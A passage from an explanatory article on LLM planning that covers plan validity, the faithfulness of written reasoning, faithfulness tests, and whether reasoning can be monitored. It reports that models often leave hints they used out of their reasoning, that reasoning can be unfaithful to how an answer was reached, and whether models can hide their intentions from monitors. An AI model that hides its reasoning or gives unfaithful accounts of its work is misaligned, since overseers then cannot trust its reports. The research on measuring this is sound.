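*P*(correct) = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which Latplan also uses to turn a score into a number between 0 and 1.

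*θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulties. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. If the parts are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability, which covers questions such as whether an action is possible now, but did little for the second, which covers whether a goal or fact is reachable at all.

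### A valid plan and a faithful account

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) lists the three conditions for a valid plan: the program can parse every action, each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the goal is true at the end. These conditions don't depend on how the plan was found, so a lucky guess can meet them.

A search trace can likewise be valid without being faithful. A transformer could work out the route through the nine-square maze internally and then write a perfect A* log that played no part in its choice. A log with an illegal step could also be faithful, if it shows a mistake the network really made. A* itself doesn't have this problem, because the program writes each line as it carries out that step.

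Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that in blocks world it often used the simple method of unstacking everything first. A reader can confirm this from the moves in the plan, but the rest of the reasoning is harder to confirm and may be incomplete. Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini gives access to its reasoning tokens, while Kambhampati and colleagues say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all withhold the actual text.

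*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests of written reasoning, in which researchers remove it, insert mistakes, rephrase it or replace it with meaningless tokens, and see whether the answer changes. Another test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the model mentions using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned using hints in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 study in which 12 open-weight models had faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training methods predicted those scores better than model size did, which agrees with the paper's own tests of 16 frontier models.

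These percentages are hard to compare, because a model can depend on its reasoning and still leave a hint out of it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) adds that the result depends on the classifier that grades the text.

Unfaithful reasoning may still be useful for catching bad behaviour. Puduppully and colleagues cite work that found most current frontier models fairly easy, though not perfectly so, to monitor through their reasoning. They also cite evidence that models have trouble hiding their intentions on tasks that require them to write out steps. But their own results show that a model can need its written steps and still get them wrong.

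In one study, people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when they saw the reasoning or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues, who describe the study, recommend that people base their trust on checks of the solution instead.

For plans in PDDL, such checks can do more than have VAL report whether a plan is valid. The actions' preconditions and effects are the same whoever wrote the plan, so a program can trace why Gemini's plan needs a certain step, or use a planner to work out what would happen without it. The answers would explain the plan without relying on Gemini's account of how it found the plan.
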